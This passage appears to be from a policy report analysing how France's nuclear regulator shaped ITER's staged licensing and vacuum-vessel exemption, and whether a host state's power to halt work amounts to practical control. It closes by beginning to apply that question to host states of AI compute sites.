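In January 2022, ASN told ITER to submit a finalised design and complete safety demonstrations. Almost five years later, ITER has finished neither. It offered instead to prove the reactor's safety in stages, each using lessons from the one before, and ASN agreed to discuss this. In 2026 ASN's successor, ASNR, exempted the vacuum vessel from an entire set of rules at ITER's request. Although ITER must formally obey ASNR's decisions, in practice the two have been negotiating, and both have changed their positions. ASNR has more bargaining power because, unlike ITER, it can wait.

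### The 2024 plan

Pietro Barabaschi, the Director-General, took a new schedule to the ITER Council in June 2024. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, gives these target dates:

| Milestone | Target |
|---|---|
| Closing the cryostat | 2033 |
| First fusion experiments, with deuterium only | 2035 |
| Full magnetic field and plasma current | 2036 |
| First experiments with deuterium and tritium | 2039 |
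| Tenfold energy gain | 2044 |

The previous plan, from 2016, scheduled first plasma for 2025 and tritium for 2035, so first plasma has been delayed by about ten years but tritium by only four. According to *ITER's new project baseline*, a summary by the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM, ITER would originally have started with a less complete machine. Before starting, it will now install the divertor, which removes heat and waste gas, and the blocks that shield the vessel, so that it can do useful research from the beginning.

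The last two dates fall after October 2037, when the treaty would normally require ITER to stop experimenting. ITER plans to use tritium two years after that deadline. If the members agreed on the longest possible extension, the deadline would move only to 2047, three years after the planned tenfold gain.

The Council endorsed the overall approach and, subject to approval from the members' capitals, the spending up to the end of 2028. The European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that the estimated cost of Europe's contribution had risen by 4.2 billion euros to 25.8 billion, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) repeats an estimate of 22 billion for the entire project. The two figures must have different bases, since Europe pays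 less than half of the construction cost. Neither shows how much is spent on satisfying the regulator.

ITER will operate in three phases. The first uses hydrogen and deuterium and takes the machine to its full plasma current of 15 million amperes. The second, DT-1, introduces tritium and is meant to achieve the tenfold gain for 300 to 500 seconds. According to slides by Bécoulet, ITER's head of engineering, DT-1 will use a hundredth of the neutron exposure planned for the machine's lifetime. The third phase, DT-2, covers the rest of the programme.

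The most visible design change is that tungsten replaces beryllium in the first wall, the layer of panels facing the plasma. Barabaschi gives several reasons. When a plasma collapses suddenly, melted beryllium can bridge the gaps between pieces of the wall, and electric currents flowing through it then produce forces large enough to break a component. Beryllium is toxic, it erodes quickly, and the eroded material traps tritium. Designers of future power reactors have also settled on tungsten, so they would have learned less from a beryllium wall.

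A plasma can tolerate only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium before it radiates away too much heat, so ITER is adding microwave heating, doubling the original 20 megawatts for the first phase and tripling it for DT-1. It also needs a system to coat the inside of the vessel with boron, because tungsten does not absorb stray oxygen as beryllium would have. Manufacturers had already finished more than half of the steel blocks that carry the wall panels, so designers are adjusting the panels' thickness to fit.

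For the first phase, ITER will use a temporary wall with no water cooling, so a collapsing plasma could damage it without causing a leak. Operators can learn to control the machine before they install the final wall.

### A safety case built in stages

A safety case for the reactor's whole life has to predict several things that nobody has measured in a machine like ITER. Barabaschi lists the production of dust and radioactive corrosion products, the amount of tritium that stays in the walls, and the reliability of the equipment. Smaller tokamaks and computer models give estimates, but the actual measurements can only come from ITER. The project therefore needed permission to operate before it could collect the data required to get that permission.

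Licensing ITER in stages is a way out of this circle. Before each phase, ITER will update its safety report in as much detail as the design and evidence then allow, and ASNR will decide whether to let it continue. The first phase should show how much dust the tungsten wall produces and how well the equipment holds up, while the machine contains almost no tritium. ITER will use these results in its safety case for DT-1, and the DT-1 results in its safety case for DT-2.

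The low neutron exposure in DT-1 makes the first tritium stage much easier to justify. If the whole-life figure is the licence limit of 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre, DT-1 has an allowance of 0.003. At 500 megawatts of fusion power, and with roughly 700 square metres of wall, the neutrons carry about 0.57 megawatts to each square metre. ITER would use up the allowance in

0.003 / 0.57 ≈ 0.0053 years

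or about 46 hours of full power, enough for some 400 pulses of 400 seconds. The steel would become far less radioactive than after a full programme, and workers and robots would face lower doses during maintenance.

The staged approach does not reduce radiation during a pulse, which depends on the power at that moment. A 500-megawatt pulse gives off as many neutrons per second in DT-1 as it would in DT-2, so the shielding around the machine has to be adequate from the first such pulse. The slab and the vessel also have to be strong enough from the start. The welds that join the sectors must last through DT-2, and engineers would have to deal with any problem that emerged in DT-1 inside a radioactive machine. The staged approach therefore answers ASN's doubts about accidents and long-term exposure better than its doubts about the building and the sectors.

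ASN's first reaction was cautious but favourable. In its report on 2023, it said it was "not opposed" to the step-by-step method with an extra hold point between a first fusion phase at reduced power and the final phase at full power. Bécoulet's slides suggest that ITER later became more ambitious about the first phase, DT-1, in which only the total exposure is low, since a tenfold gain needs high power. The following year, ASN acknowledged that ITER was having difficulty producing a conclusive safety case for the reactor's entire life.

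In the ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*, the seven members, through the ITER Council, also expressed appreciation for the renewed dialogue with ASN on staged licensing, which underpins the three phases of the schedule. ASN's consent had become part of the plan the members were about to fund.

ASNR has not yet approved the new approach in a binding decision. To do so, it has to amend the requirements it set in 2013. The amendment doesn't need the government's involvement, unlike the change to the site's perimeter. In its report on 2025, ASNR still expected ITER to apply for the amendment in 2026, with an overall view of the design changes and their effects on safety and the environment. But Barabaschi wrote in 2025 that ITER had already submitted a request to update the requirements. That may have been a first version that ASNR considered incomplete.

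### Which changes came from the regulator

Sorting the changes by cause takes some judgement, because several have more than one. This table compares them with ASN's objections of January 2022.

| Change | Does it answer ASN's objections? | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case in stages | Yes, on accidental releases and long-term exposure | ITER could not predict the behaviour of the machine over its whole life |
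| Low neutron exposure in DT-1 | Partly; it postpones the planned excess over the licence limit | Reaches the main scientific goal before the machine is highly radioactive |
| Tungsten wall | Indirectly, through less trapped tritium | Damage from collapsing plasmas, toxicity, relevance to power reactors |
| Repair of the sector edges | Yes | The welding robots needed accurate edges anyway |
| Repair of the thermal shields | No | Cracked cooling pipes |
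| Temporary wall | No | Risk of water leaks |
| Extra heating | No | Tungsten in the plasma |
| Cold tests of some magnet coils | No | Finding faults before installation |

The regulator influenced the order in which ITER will demonstrate safety much more than it influenced the hardware. Barabaschi lists easier licensing among the benefits of tungsten, but the mechanical and scientific reasons would probably have been enough to justify the switch. The change also gave ITER something new to justify, since inspectors wanted to know in 2025 what accidents the boron system could cause.

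Of the regulator's objections, ITER has most fully answered the one about the misshapen sectors. Welders added metal to the sectors' edges by hand and with partly mechanised equipment, and portable milling machines then cut the edges back to the right shape. According to the ITER Organization, all the sectors delivered since 2022 that needed repair had been repaired by the end of 2025. Sectors 2 and 3 had not yet arrived, and work on their edges was to follow at the factories and on the site.

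A new welding sequence also changed the effect of the hold point. ITER had intended to weld the sectors together in groups of three, which would have required ASNR's agreement soon after the first few modules were in place. It will now place all nine in the pit and then weld them simultaneously, with robots working around the ring, so it can spend more than two years installing modules before it needs permission to join any of them. There is no evidence that ITER chose the sequence for this reason, and welding the whole ring evenly should help to control distortion. But the change gave both sides time to negotiate while work continued on the most closely watched part of the project.

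### Why the vacuum vessel left the pressure rules

The clearest case of ITER influencing the regulator is ASNR's decision of 14 April 2026. France has its own legal class for nuclear pressure equipment, within the rules that also implement the European Pressure Equipment Directive. ITER's vacuum vessel was put in this class early in the project. The class suits the steel vessel of an ordinary power reactor, which holds very hot water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If such a vessel burst, the pressure would drive the accident.

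ITER's vessel has two walls with cooling water between them, so it does contain a fluid under pressure. But the water pushes on the walls far less than the magnets can. When a plasma carrying 15 million amperes collapses, it induces large currents in the surrounding steel. These currents cross the machine's magnetic field and the steel feels a force. For a current I flowing along a length L at right angles to a field B, the force is

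F = I × L × B

A current of one million amperes flowing along one metre of the vessel wall, in a field of 5.3 tesla, would produce a force of 5.3 million newtons, about the weight of 540 tonnes. ITER's engineers designed the vessel mainly to withstand forces of this kind.

French law already excluded certain equipment from its pressure equipment rules if pressure was not a significant factor in the design. On 5 March 2025, ITER asked the environment ministry to apply that exclusion to the vessel, and in June the ministry passed the request to ASNR. In their December opinion, ASNR's technical experts agreed that the forces from the cooling water were small compared with the electromagnetic forces. A public consultation followed in the spring. ITER had no comments on the draft, and three commissioners signed the decision thirteen months after ITER's request.

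Barabaschi made the issue a priority soon after he took office in 2022, according to ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). ITER's persistence probably explains why ASNR considered the question in 2025 and not years later. The reasoning behind the decision suggests it was a correction rather than a concession to that persistence, since the exclusion was in the law, the physics supports it, and the regulator's experts checked the calculation.

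Other countries have gone further. Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) notes that Britain regulates fusion machines the way it regulates users of radioactive material outside the nuclear industry. In France, ITER remains a basic nuclear installation, its vessel still counts as equipment important for protecting people and the environment, and ASNR still supervises how ITER designs, makes and monitors the vessel.

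### What ASNR asked for in return

Most of the decision sets conditions on the exemption. ASNR gave ITER twelve months from publication, until about April 2027, to list the safety requirements for the vessel and the parts each one covers. ITER must include the list in its file for the hold point on assembly. It must also explain how it will manage the change from sectors manufactured under the pressure rules to assembly under the new rules.

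A third party must check the manufacture, installation and repair of the parts concerned. ITER appoints this inspector and decides what it checks and how often. But the inspector must hold the regulator's accreditation for inspecting nuclear pressure equipment, so the vessel will have the same kind of inspector as it would have had under the old rules.

ITER also has to write a criterion for the welds between sectors. Inspection of long welds in thick steel nearly always finds small flaws, and someone must decide which ones can stay. Engineers usually work this out from fracture mechanics. For a crack of depth a in metal under a stress σ, they calculate

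K = Y σ √(πa)

where Y depends on the shape of the crack and the part. The crack may spread suddenly if K exceeds the toughness of the metal, so halving the stress makes a crack four times as deep tolerable. ASNR did not prescribe a formula or a maximum size. It required a criterion that reflects current engineering practice and is compatible with preventing a sudden rupture.

This is probably the most valuable part of the decision for ITER. When Barabaschi welcomed the decision, he singled out guidelines on the largest permissible defects. A limit borrowed from pressure vessels might have forced welders to cut out flaws that pose no danger in a tokamak and redo the welds, and each repair can distort the ring. The risk is that an operator in a hurry sets the limit too generously, though ASNR can still reject the limit when it examines the hold point file.

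At least twelve months before the first experiments, ITER must also submit a plan for monitoring and repairing the vessel in service. Inspectors will be able to reach very little of the vessel, so the plan must identify accessible zones whose condition is representative of the rest. In a presentation to contractors, the head of ITER's building programme described defending this method to ASNR as the next challenge (Belpomo, *Enjeux ITER*, 2026). ITER also wants to bake the vessel, which cleans its inner surfaces, at a lower temperature and pressure than first planned, and must analyse how this would affect the safety case.

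In ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (June 2026), the Council welcomed the exemption because it would save time and money, but gave no figure for either. It also hoped the decision would help create suitable standards for later fusion machines. Belpomo attributes the project's faster pace since 2023 partly to restored trust with ASNR and the "simplifications" that followed. ASNR, however, still criticised ITER in its report on 2025 for not taking enough account of its many design changes.

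### Seven modules and no permission to weld

ITER lowered three sector modules into the pit in April, June and November 2025, and four more in January, May, July and November 2026. Voltgrid News reports that Jens Reich, who manages the assembly programme, expects the last two to follow by early spring 2027. The previous schedule, in the slides *Machine Assembly ITER Core*, allowed until the end of 2027.

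ASNR has not agreed to any welding between the sectors. In its report on 2025, it notes that the three modules are in the pit but that assembly of the vessel may begin only after authorisation. ASNR therefore no longer treats placing a module as the start of assembly, even if the 2015 wording implies otherwise. Other welding is already under way in the pit. In February 2026, inspectors examined work on small supports attached to sector 7, asked what the supports were for, and did not object to the work (ASNR, *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 19 février 2026*, 2026).

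ITER needs to submit two files to have the hold point lifted. It had submitted one, on radiation protection and the structure under the tokamak, by the time Barabaschi wrote his 2025 paper. It planned to submit the other, on the vessel, in 2026. By early December 2026, neither ITER nor ASNR appeared to have announced that the application was complete, and ASNR had published no decision on it. In its June statement, the Council mentioned confidence in "the proposed licensing approach" but did not mention an application.

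ITER must submit its file a year before welding, so even if it completed the file in December 2026, it could not plan to start welding until December 2027, more than six months after the last module is due. Workers would need some of that time to align the modules, connect the coils and close gaps in the thermal shields. ASNR might also finish its review early. But ITER has made a wait for the regulator more likely by installing modules faster than planned.

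A long wait would matter because the welding is slow. *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang* (Hochwarth, 2026) describes a welding campaign of about 30 months, with twelve robots and more than ten tonnes of filler metal. The ITER Organization expects to resume fitting equipment inside the vessel in early 2029, once all the sectors form one ring. That is less than two years after the last module arrives, so either Hochwarth's 30 months include preparation or one of the estimates is wrong.

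It is also unclear how much of its 2022 demand ASNR will insist on. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 30 juillet 2026* (2026) shows that in July 2026 ITER was still choosing between two kinds of pump for systems that form part of the first barrier against a release. The inspectors asked only to be told which kind it chose. If ASNR still required a finalised design for everything connected to the vessel, ITER could not start welding in 2027. ASNR seems more likely to accept firm limits for the parts whose design is not yet settled, which would be close to what Bécoulet thought the regulator should have received in the first place.

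### Do the installed modules put pressure on the regulator?

Nine modules will probably be in the pit by the time ASNR rules. In June 2025, ITER also chose Westinghouse to weld the vacuum vessel (ITER Organization, *Westinghouse wins major contract for vacuum vessel welding*), under a contract that Inspenet values at 180 million dollars. The schedule for everything that follows until 2033 depends on the assembly of the machine. A refusal would leave an expensive workforce idle, and seven governments would want an explanation.

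ITER can answer that it has done nothing permanent, because it lifted a module back out in 2023 and took it apart, and could do so again. This argument is weaker now than when the pit held only one module. The seventh module went in between two others, with as little as 48 millimetres to spare at the sides, and ITER had finished connecting the coils of the first two in December 2025. Removing a module from a full ring would mean undoing such connections and lifting the module past its neighbours. The modules are still separate, but each one makes the arrangement harder to reverse, and reversibility was the test ASN applied in 2022.

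The regulator's past decisions are mixed evidence of its willingness to stop construction. In 2014, ASN let ITER pour the slab and put off the question of the slab's margins, which suggests it was reluctant to halt work. But in 2022 it refused permission partly because of those margins, even though several magnets were in the pit and the first module was nearly ready.

The exemption ASNR granted in April 2026 is poor evidence of pressure on the regulator. Four modules were already in place, but ITER had requested the exemption before the first was installed, and the engineering argument would have been the same if none had been.

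Work already done has put pressure on ITER itself. In slides shown at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026) in Trieste, ITER acknowledges that engineers had already identified the errors in the sector edges when they reconsidered welding in the pit after installing the first module in May 2022. ITER had gone ahead with a sector it knew to be misshapen. ASNR has less reason to make that kind of mistake, because it does not pay for the modules and gains nothing from meeting the schedule. The members would pay for a refusal, which gives ITER a strong reason to satisfy the regulator before the last module arrives.

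Pressure could still influence ASNR in a less obvious way, because staged licensing gives it options between approval and refusal. It could allow the welding and defer an unresolved question about shielding or neutron exposure to DT-1 or DT-2, as it did with the slab. Deferral may be reasonable, since some questions depend on later experiments. But it would also let ASNR avoid telling seven governments to leave nine modules unwelded in the pit, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive was behind the decision.

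The order of the phases limits the harm from postponing a question. If DT-1 succeeds, the members will have their tenfold gain before they need permission for DT-2, so a refusal then would harm them less than one at the start. Postponing questions that depend on the welds, the slab or the shape of the vessel is much more dangerous, because ITER will not be able to correct these later at a reasonable cost. The best evidence of whether the modules have influenced ASNR will therefore be how it treats those three subjects in its hold-point decision, and whether it is prepared to leave a complete ring of modules waiting until it has an answer.

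## When a power to stop becomes practical control

ASNR decides when ITER may weld its vacuum vessel. The seven members, through the Council and the Director-General, decided to line the vessel with tungsten, attempt fusion in 2035 and introduce tritium in 2039. France takes part in the welding decision through its regulator, but in the other decisions only through Europe's seat on the Council. France would control the project only if it could use the permit to get its way on everything else.

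### Blocking, directing and controlling

Blocking power is the ability to prevent or halt an action. Directing power is the ability to choose the action, the people who carry it out and the people who benefit. A state has practical control if it gets its way on the decisions that matter, regardless of the formal rules.

Practical control depends on both the host's pressure and the project's resistance. Robert Dahl's essay *The Concept of Power* (1957) cites the psychologist John R. P. French, who defined A's power over B as the greatest force A can exert on B minus the greatest resistance B can mobilise. By that measure, a host that can apply heavy pressure may still have little power over a project that can resist equally strongly.

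The power to direct ITER belongs to its members, who have often used it slowly. *Star power* (Mollard, 2015) reports that some arguments among the partners had gone unresolved for six years when Bernard Bigot became Director-General in 2015. Members have also affected the project by leaving it. The United States withdrew in 1998 over the price of 10 billion euros, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. By 2001 the remaining partners had a revised design at half the cost, and the United States rejoined in 2003. The French regulator can reject a design but leaves the project to draw up a replacement, and it has never changed the machine on that scale.

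### What a veto is worth in a vote

In a 1971 paper, the sociologist James Coleman proposed numerical measures that distinguish the power to block from the power to direct. Leech (2002) argues in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting* that later writers wrongly treated Coleman's measures as a variant of an older index.

Coleman counts every way in which n voters can divide into yes and no, which is 2ⁿ. Let ω be the number of divisions in which the motion passes. Let ηᵢ be the number of those in which voter i is decisive, meaning that the motion would fail if i changed sides. Then:

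Power to prevent action = ηᵢ / ω

Power to initiate action = ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − ω)

Voter i's power to prevent is the share of successful motions that voter i could have defeated by voting no. Voter i's power to initiate is the share of failed motions that voter i could have made pass by voting yes.

Suppose seven equal members decide by simple majority, and a regulator must also agree. The eight voters can divide in 256 ways. A motion passes in the 64 where the regulator and at least four members vote yes. The regulator is decisive in all 64, so its power to prevent is 64/64 = 1 and its power to initiate is 64/192 = 0.33. A member is decisive only if the regulator agrees and exactly three of the other six members do, which can happen in 20 ways. A member's power to prevent is therefore 20/64 = 0.31, and its power to initiate is 20/192 = 0.10.

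The regulator in this model can defeat any motion, but in two-thirds of the cases where a motion fails, it would have failed even with the regulator's support. Without the regulator, each member would score 0.31 on both measures. Adding the regulator does not change the members' ability to block motions, but it greatly reduces their ability to pass them.

The table adds two versions that are closer to ITER's voting rule than this one. One uses the weights the European Commission described in 2006, with three votes for Euratom, one for each other member and six needed to pass. The other requires unanimity, as the Council does for its largest decisions. Each cell gives the power to prevent, then the power to initiate.

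| Rule | Regulator | Euratom | Each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven equal members, simple majority, no regulator | – | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
| The same, with a regulator | 1 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.10 |
| ITER's weights, with a regulator | 1 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| Unanimity, with a regulator | 1 / 0.004 | 1 / 0.004 | 1 / 0.004 |

With ITER's voting weights, Euratom can block almost as much as the regulator can. Where decisions require unanimity, every member has a complete veto. Any of the seven members can already block the total budget or the appointment of a new Director-General, but nobody concludes from this that India or South Korea controls ITER.

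Leech makes the same point about the International Monetary Fund, where the United States insisted on a veto over major decisions. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, objected that a high threshold would limit the Americans' power to make changes as much as it increased their power to stop them. At the 85% majority the Fund requires for special decisions, the United States can block any such decision but has almost no power to initiate one.

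These numbers are based on the assumption that every division of the votes is equally likely, and they don't account for who drafts the proposals. The regulator and the Council never vote together, so the model fits only actions that need the consent of both, such as a major design change. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968), an earlier version of the paper, warned that the power given by rules is not enough to predict behaviour.

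For the question of control, a more serious limit is Coleman's assumption that a decision has fixed consequences that nobody can bargain over. If voters can sell their consent for a share of the proceeds, the Shapley–Shubik index, which Coleman rejected for ordinary decisions, is more suitable. A voter's index is the probability that, when voters join a coalition one at a time in random order, that voter's arrival makes it a winning coalition. In the model with seven equal members, the regulator completes the coalition whenever at least four members have joined first, which happens in half of all orders. Its index is therefore 0.5, against 0.07 for each member. If French consent were for sale, it would be worth as much in this model as the consent of all seven members together.

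### Who writes the proposal

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, the political scientist Tsebelis (2000) considers who drafts a proposal, which Coleman leaves out. He calls anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo a veto player. By this definition, ASNR is a veto player at every hold point. Adding veto players generally makes change harder, but the player who writes the proposal has an advantage over one who can only accept or reject it. He argues that this is why the US Congress has more influence over legislation than the president, who can sign or veto a bill but cannot rewrite it.

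As an invented example, suppose engineers rate the protection that a design for ITER provides from 0 to 10. ITER would like a 3, because protection costs money. The regulator would like a 7 but prefers any design rated 5 or more to no reactor. If ITER can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers a 5 and the regulator accepts. If the regulator could choose the design, it would choose a 7, as long as ITER still thought the reactor worth building.

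ASNR's position is between these two cases. ITER writes the safety case, but the regulator writes the requirements it must meet and can explain in a refusal what it wants next time. It can also refuse more than once. ITER applied to start assembly in 2020 and again in 2021, and has yet to complete a third application. Repeated refusals could push ITER's offer from 5 towards 7. However, this bargaining is only about protection, and ASNR has no comparable way to put forward its own research programme or choose a supplier.

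Tsebelis also shows that a new veto player makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the existing ones. ITER's largest decisions need unanimity, so a regulator whose strictness fell within the members' range would not change them. Unlike the seven members, ASNR does not pay for delays, so it is probably stricter than any of them, which is why its veto matters.

A veto preserves the status quo, which at ITER is an unfinished reactor. The members are paying for that reactor, so they may be willing to make large concessions to end a delay, and this could turn a power to stop into practical control.

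### The case for host control

Someone who believes that a host's permits give it control can argue from four premises:

1. The regulator can lawfully halt the work.
2. The project cannot go elsewhere.
3. The legal tests leave room for aims other than safety.
4. The host government can steer the regulator.

If all four premises hold, the host has practical control. The argument applies to any shared facility, including an AI data centre, but it fails if any of the premises is false. A project that could move would not have to give in. If the legal tests excluded other aims, a refusal based on those aims would be unlawful. If the government could not steer the regulator, the power to stop would belong to commissioners who would gain nothing from a concession.

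To turn a power to stop into practical control, the host must also be willing to carry out its threat to refuse. If refusing would hurt the host more than the concession is worth, the members can wait for it to back down.

At ITER, the premise that the regulator can halt the work holds for work that has not started. ASNR can withhold its agreement to the next stage without proving a danger, and five such stages remain between the first weld between sectors and the first deuterium-tritium plasma. It has less power to interrupt work it has already allowed, and it is doubtful that it could enforce an order against an organisation with legal immunity outside an emergency. The power to withhold agreement is still enough for the argument, because a project that cannot pass its next stage will eventually run out of other work.

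### Nowhere else to go

The premise that the project cannot leave is the strongest of the four, and economists have a theory of what follows from it. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), describes investments that lose much of their value if used elsewhere or for another purpose. A buyer can choose among many suppliers before making such an investment, but afterwards the buyer and supplier have only each other to deal with.

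UBS quotes an example from Oliver Hart, another economist. Many power companies could build a plant beside a coal mine, but the one that does so comes to depend on that mine, because bringing coal from elsewhere is expensive. The mine's owner can then demand a higher price. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

ITER went through the same change. The partners disagreed about the site for 18 months before Europe and Japan settled on Cadarache in 2005. While France was still one of several candidates, the partners could compare its terms with a rival's. Since then, builders have poured the slab and begun lowering the vessel's modules into the pit. The magnets and vessel sectors fit no other machine, and moving them would require a new foundation and licence.

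France and the ITER members depend on each other, a situation Williamson calls bilateral dependency. France cannot find another tenant for a half-finished tokamak building. It also cannot leave the Headquarters Agreement early and must eventually take over the site. If the members gave up after tritium operation had begun, France would have radioactive steel on its territory and an incomplete dismantling fund. France will therefore have more reason to keep the members at the site after the first tritium experiments than it has today.

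Williamson writes that most people do what they have promised most of the time, and that exploitation becomes a risk when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high. Parties that foresee this can bring both sides under one owner or sign a long contract with commitments that are costly to break. ITER's members and the French state cannot come under one owner, so the members have to rely on agreements. One clause in the Headquarters Agreement protects well against hold-up by requiring France to pay if a change in its own rules makes dismantling more expensive. The agreement has no such clause for construction, where a hold-up would cost the members most.

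### What a refusal would cost

A rough calculation shows what France could demand. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that each month of delay costs the project 20 million euros, and that France could credibly threaten a refusal lasting 12 months:

20 million × 12 = 240 million euros

The project would save money by accepting any demand that cost it less than 240 million, if it believed the threat and expected no more to follow. But with five approvals still to come, it would be hard to rule out further demands, since a host that got what it asked for once could try again at the next stage.

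The assumed monthly cost is the right order of magnitude. Mollard reported in 2015 that every year of delay added 200 million euros, or about 17 million a month. The 2024 plan added 5 billion euros for a delay of about ten years, or about 42 million a month, though some of that money pays for repairs and extra equipment. On these figures, the most France could demand for a 12-month refusal would be between 200 and 500 million euros.

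If the members share the cost of delay as they share the cost of construction, Europe pays 45.6% of it:

0.456 × 240 million ≈ 109 million euros

Each of the other six would lose about 22 million. In a standoff, Europe would lose 9.1 million a month, while China and Japan would each lose 1.8 million, so waiting would cost the host's side the most.

France could still gain from threatening a delay, because Europe loses 109 million euros only if France carries out the threat. Suppose France demanded 100 million euros of unnecessary work for French companies, and the project gave in at once. Nobody would pay for a delay, and the members outside Europe would pay 54 million euros for work that went to Europe.

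France bears only part of the European share of the cost, so it would lose less than the calculation suggests, while other European countries would be paying for a benefit to French firms. Cost-sharing therefore restrains France mainly through these countries, which would have good reason to object and could do so through Euratom and the Commission.

The value of a threat also depends on whether anything else is holding up the project. If a 12-month refusal overlapped with ten months of repairs, it would add only two months of delay, and the project should pay at most 40 million euros to avoid it. A similar overlap occurred after 2022. *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks* (Physics Today, August 2023) reported that repairs could take up to two years and that the regulator's concerns were still unresolved. A French official who had tried to sell ITER its permit that summer would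 have had little to offer, since ITER could not have used it. From mid-2027, when all nine modules should be in the pit, each month of refusal could delay the project by a full month.

### Safety reasons and other reasons

A regulator has a great deal of discretion when it assesses a machine nobody has built before. Requirement 174-07, for instance, does not state how much proof is enough. A project of this size always has real defects, so a regulator with a motive other than safety could insist that the operator resolve one immediately, even if it would have let a more favoured operator deal with it later.

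The regulator has discretion over how much safety to require, but may not use it for other purposes. French courts can annul a decision that uses a power for a purpose other than its own (*détournement de pouvoir*), though this is hard to prove. A licensing decision could not include a demand for contracts or jobs. Someone would have to make that demand in private, and the regulator would then have to find technical grounds to justify approving or refusing the licence. Because ASNR must publish its expert assessments, outsiders could see if it had asked for much more than its own experts thought necessary.

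The regulator's main decisions on ITER fit a safety motive. The refusal letter from ASN (2022) gives seven grounds, all technical, and specifies what ITER must demonstrate but leaves the choice of design to ITER. ITER itself later decided that the sectors needed major repairs. In 2026 the regulator exempted the vacuum vessel from the pressure rules, which saved the members money. The contract to weld the vessel, the work the hold point covers, went to Westinghouse, an American company.

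Russia is a better test of whether France would use licensing for political ends. A month after the refusal, Russia invaded Ukraine, which gave the French government a strong political reason to obstruct one of ITER's members. It could have done so discreetly through safety licensing, for instance by finding fault with Russian components. Yet Russia is still a member, and in 2025 ITER was still auditing Russian work on the vessel's upper ports. France may have held back out of self-interest, since Europe needs those parts too. That is also a reason to doubt that France would use the licence against any member whose components are essential to the reactor.

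Requirement 174-66 comes closest to having a mixed motive. It gives the future French dismantling operator a part in technical and financial choices. This has a legitimate safety purpose, because decisions made now will affect the people who take the reactor apart. It also protects the French budget, which will have to cover any shortfall in the dismantling fund. The members pay for a design that is easier to dismantle, and France gets some of the benefit. The licence therefore serves the host's interests to a modest extent, and the regulator imposed the requirement openly.

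None of this proves good faith, since a hidden motive would leave little trace in published letters. The members' own opinion is some further evidence of it. In June 2026 the Council, which includes Russia, China and the United States, praised the transparency and technical rigour of the exchanges with ASNR (ITER Organization, 2026). The members had a reason to be polite, because a decision on welding was still to come. But a member that suspected France of extortion would probably not have volunteered praise for the regulator's rigour.

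### Whether ministers can steer the regulator

A hold-up works only if the same party can make the demand and deliver the approval. A French minister could ask ITER's members for a favour but could not promise ASNR's agreement in return. The commissioners could agree, but they take no instructions from the government and would gain nothing from a contract for a French firm. Their independence is therefore the main obstacle to France using the permit to control ITER.

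The regulator's independence is an imperfect obstacle to a government that wants to use the licensing power to win concessions. The President could in time appoint commissioners more receptive to the government, and parliament could rewrite the authority's statute. A minister might also informally tell the commissioners what the government would prefer. These methods are slow or uncertain, so the government could not count on any of them to win a concession before a particular hold point.

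The French government has also set up posts to help the project proceed. Grammatico-Vidal describes a High Representative, appointed by the Prime Minister, who from 2005 coordinated ministries and local services to fulfil France's commitments to ITER. A mission under the regional prefect was responsible for keeping administrative procedures on schedule and bringing economic development to the region. If ministers pressed the regulator today, they would more likely ask it to speed up than to obstruct the project. That would worry people living near the reactor, but it would not give France power over the other members.

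Bernard Bigot's career suggests that a host can gain more influence by supplying people than by withholding permits. Bigot was the High Representative from 2007, ran the French atomic energy commission from 2009, and became ITER's Director-General in 2015. According to Mollard, he told the Council that he would take the job only if everyone agreed that change was needed. As Director-General he could take no instructions from France, and the members had to choose him unanimously. But he had more power to direct ITER than any French regulator has had, and he got it with the members' consent.

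### France's hold on ITER

France has strong power to block ITER through ASNR, but it does not have practical control of the project. On safety, its power goes well beyond an occasional refusal. ITER has rearranged its whole programme into stages partly to obtain the regulator's agreement. One could fairly call this control over how ITER demonstrates its safety, although ITER won the exemption for its vessel and persuaded the regulator to consider licensing in stages. The members accepted such supervision when they agreed to Article 14, but the supervision has not given France the power to choose the experiments, divide the contracts or decide who belongs to the project.

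The argument's weakest premise is that ministers can steer the regulator, and it matters only for decisions that belong to the regulator. Where ministers decide, they can demand something in return for their own approval. Currently, such approvals cover little that anyone would make concessions to get, such as changes to the site's legal perimeter.

The creation decree's commissioning deadline, 10 November 2037, gives the government much more leverage. If ITER uses up its margin of about two years, it will need the government to extend the deadline. The reactor will be almost complete by then, so the members will be at their most dependent on the site. The government could grant or delay the extension without persuading ASNR to go along with a hidden demand.

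The other members would also have something to bargain with. ITER cannot run experiments beyond October 2037 unless the Council extends the treaty, and every member must agree to that by October 2036. A member that expected France to demand concessions in return for a later commissioning deadline could withhold its vote on the extension, and France would risk being left with a reactor that had hardly run. The members would be wise to settle the treaty extension and the commissioning deadline together, while each side still needs the other's consent. They may not see the problem in time, because a delay after October 2036 could push ITER past the commissioning deadline when they had already agreed to extend the treaty. Even if ASNR acted in good faith, a 12-month safety refusal would use up half the margin before that deadline.

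## What powers a host state has over an AI compute site

The case for host control starts from the host's lawful power to halt the work. France has that power over ITER because ITER is a nuclear installation. An AI compute site, meaning a data centre with enough specialised chips to train or run the most capable AI models, contains nothing that nuclear law covers. Its host would have to rely on its national security powers and the rules for any large building that uses a lot of electricity. Legislators wrote most of these rules for other purposes, and the rules are most effective before the building opens.

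### Where the proposed sites would stand

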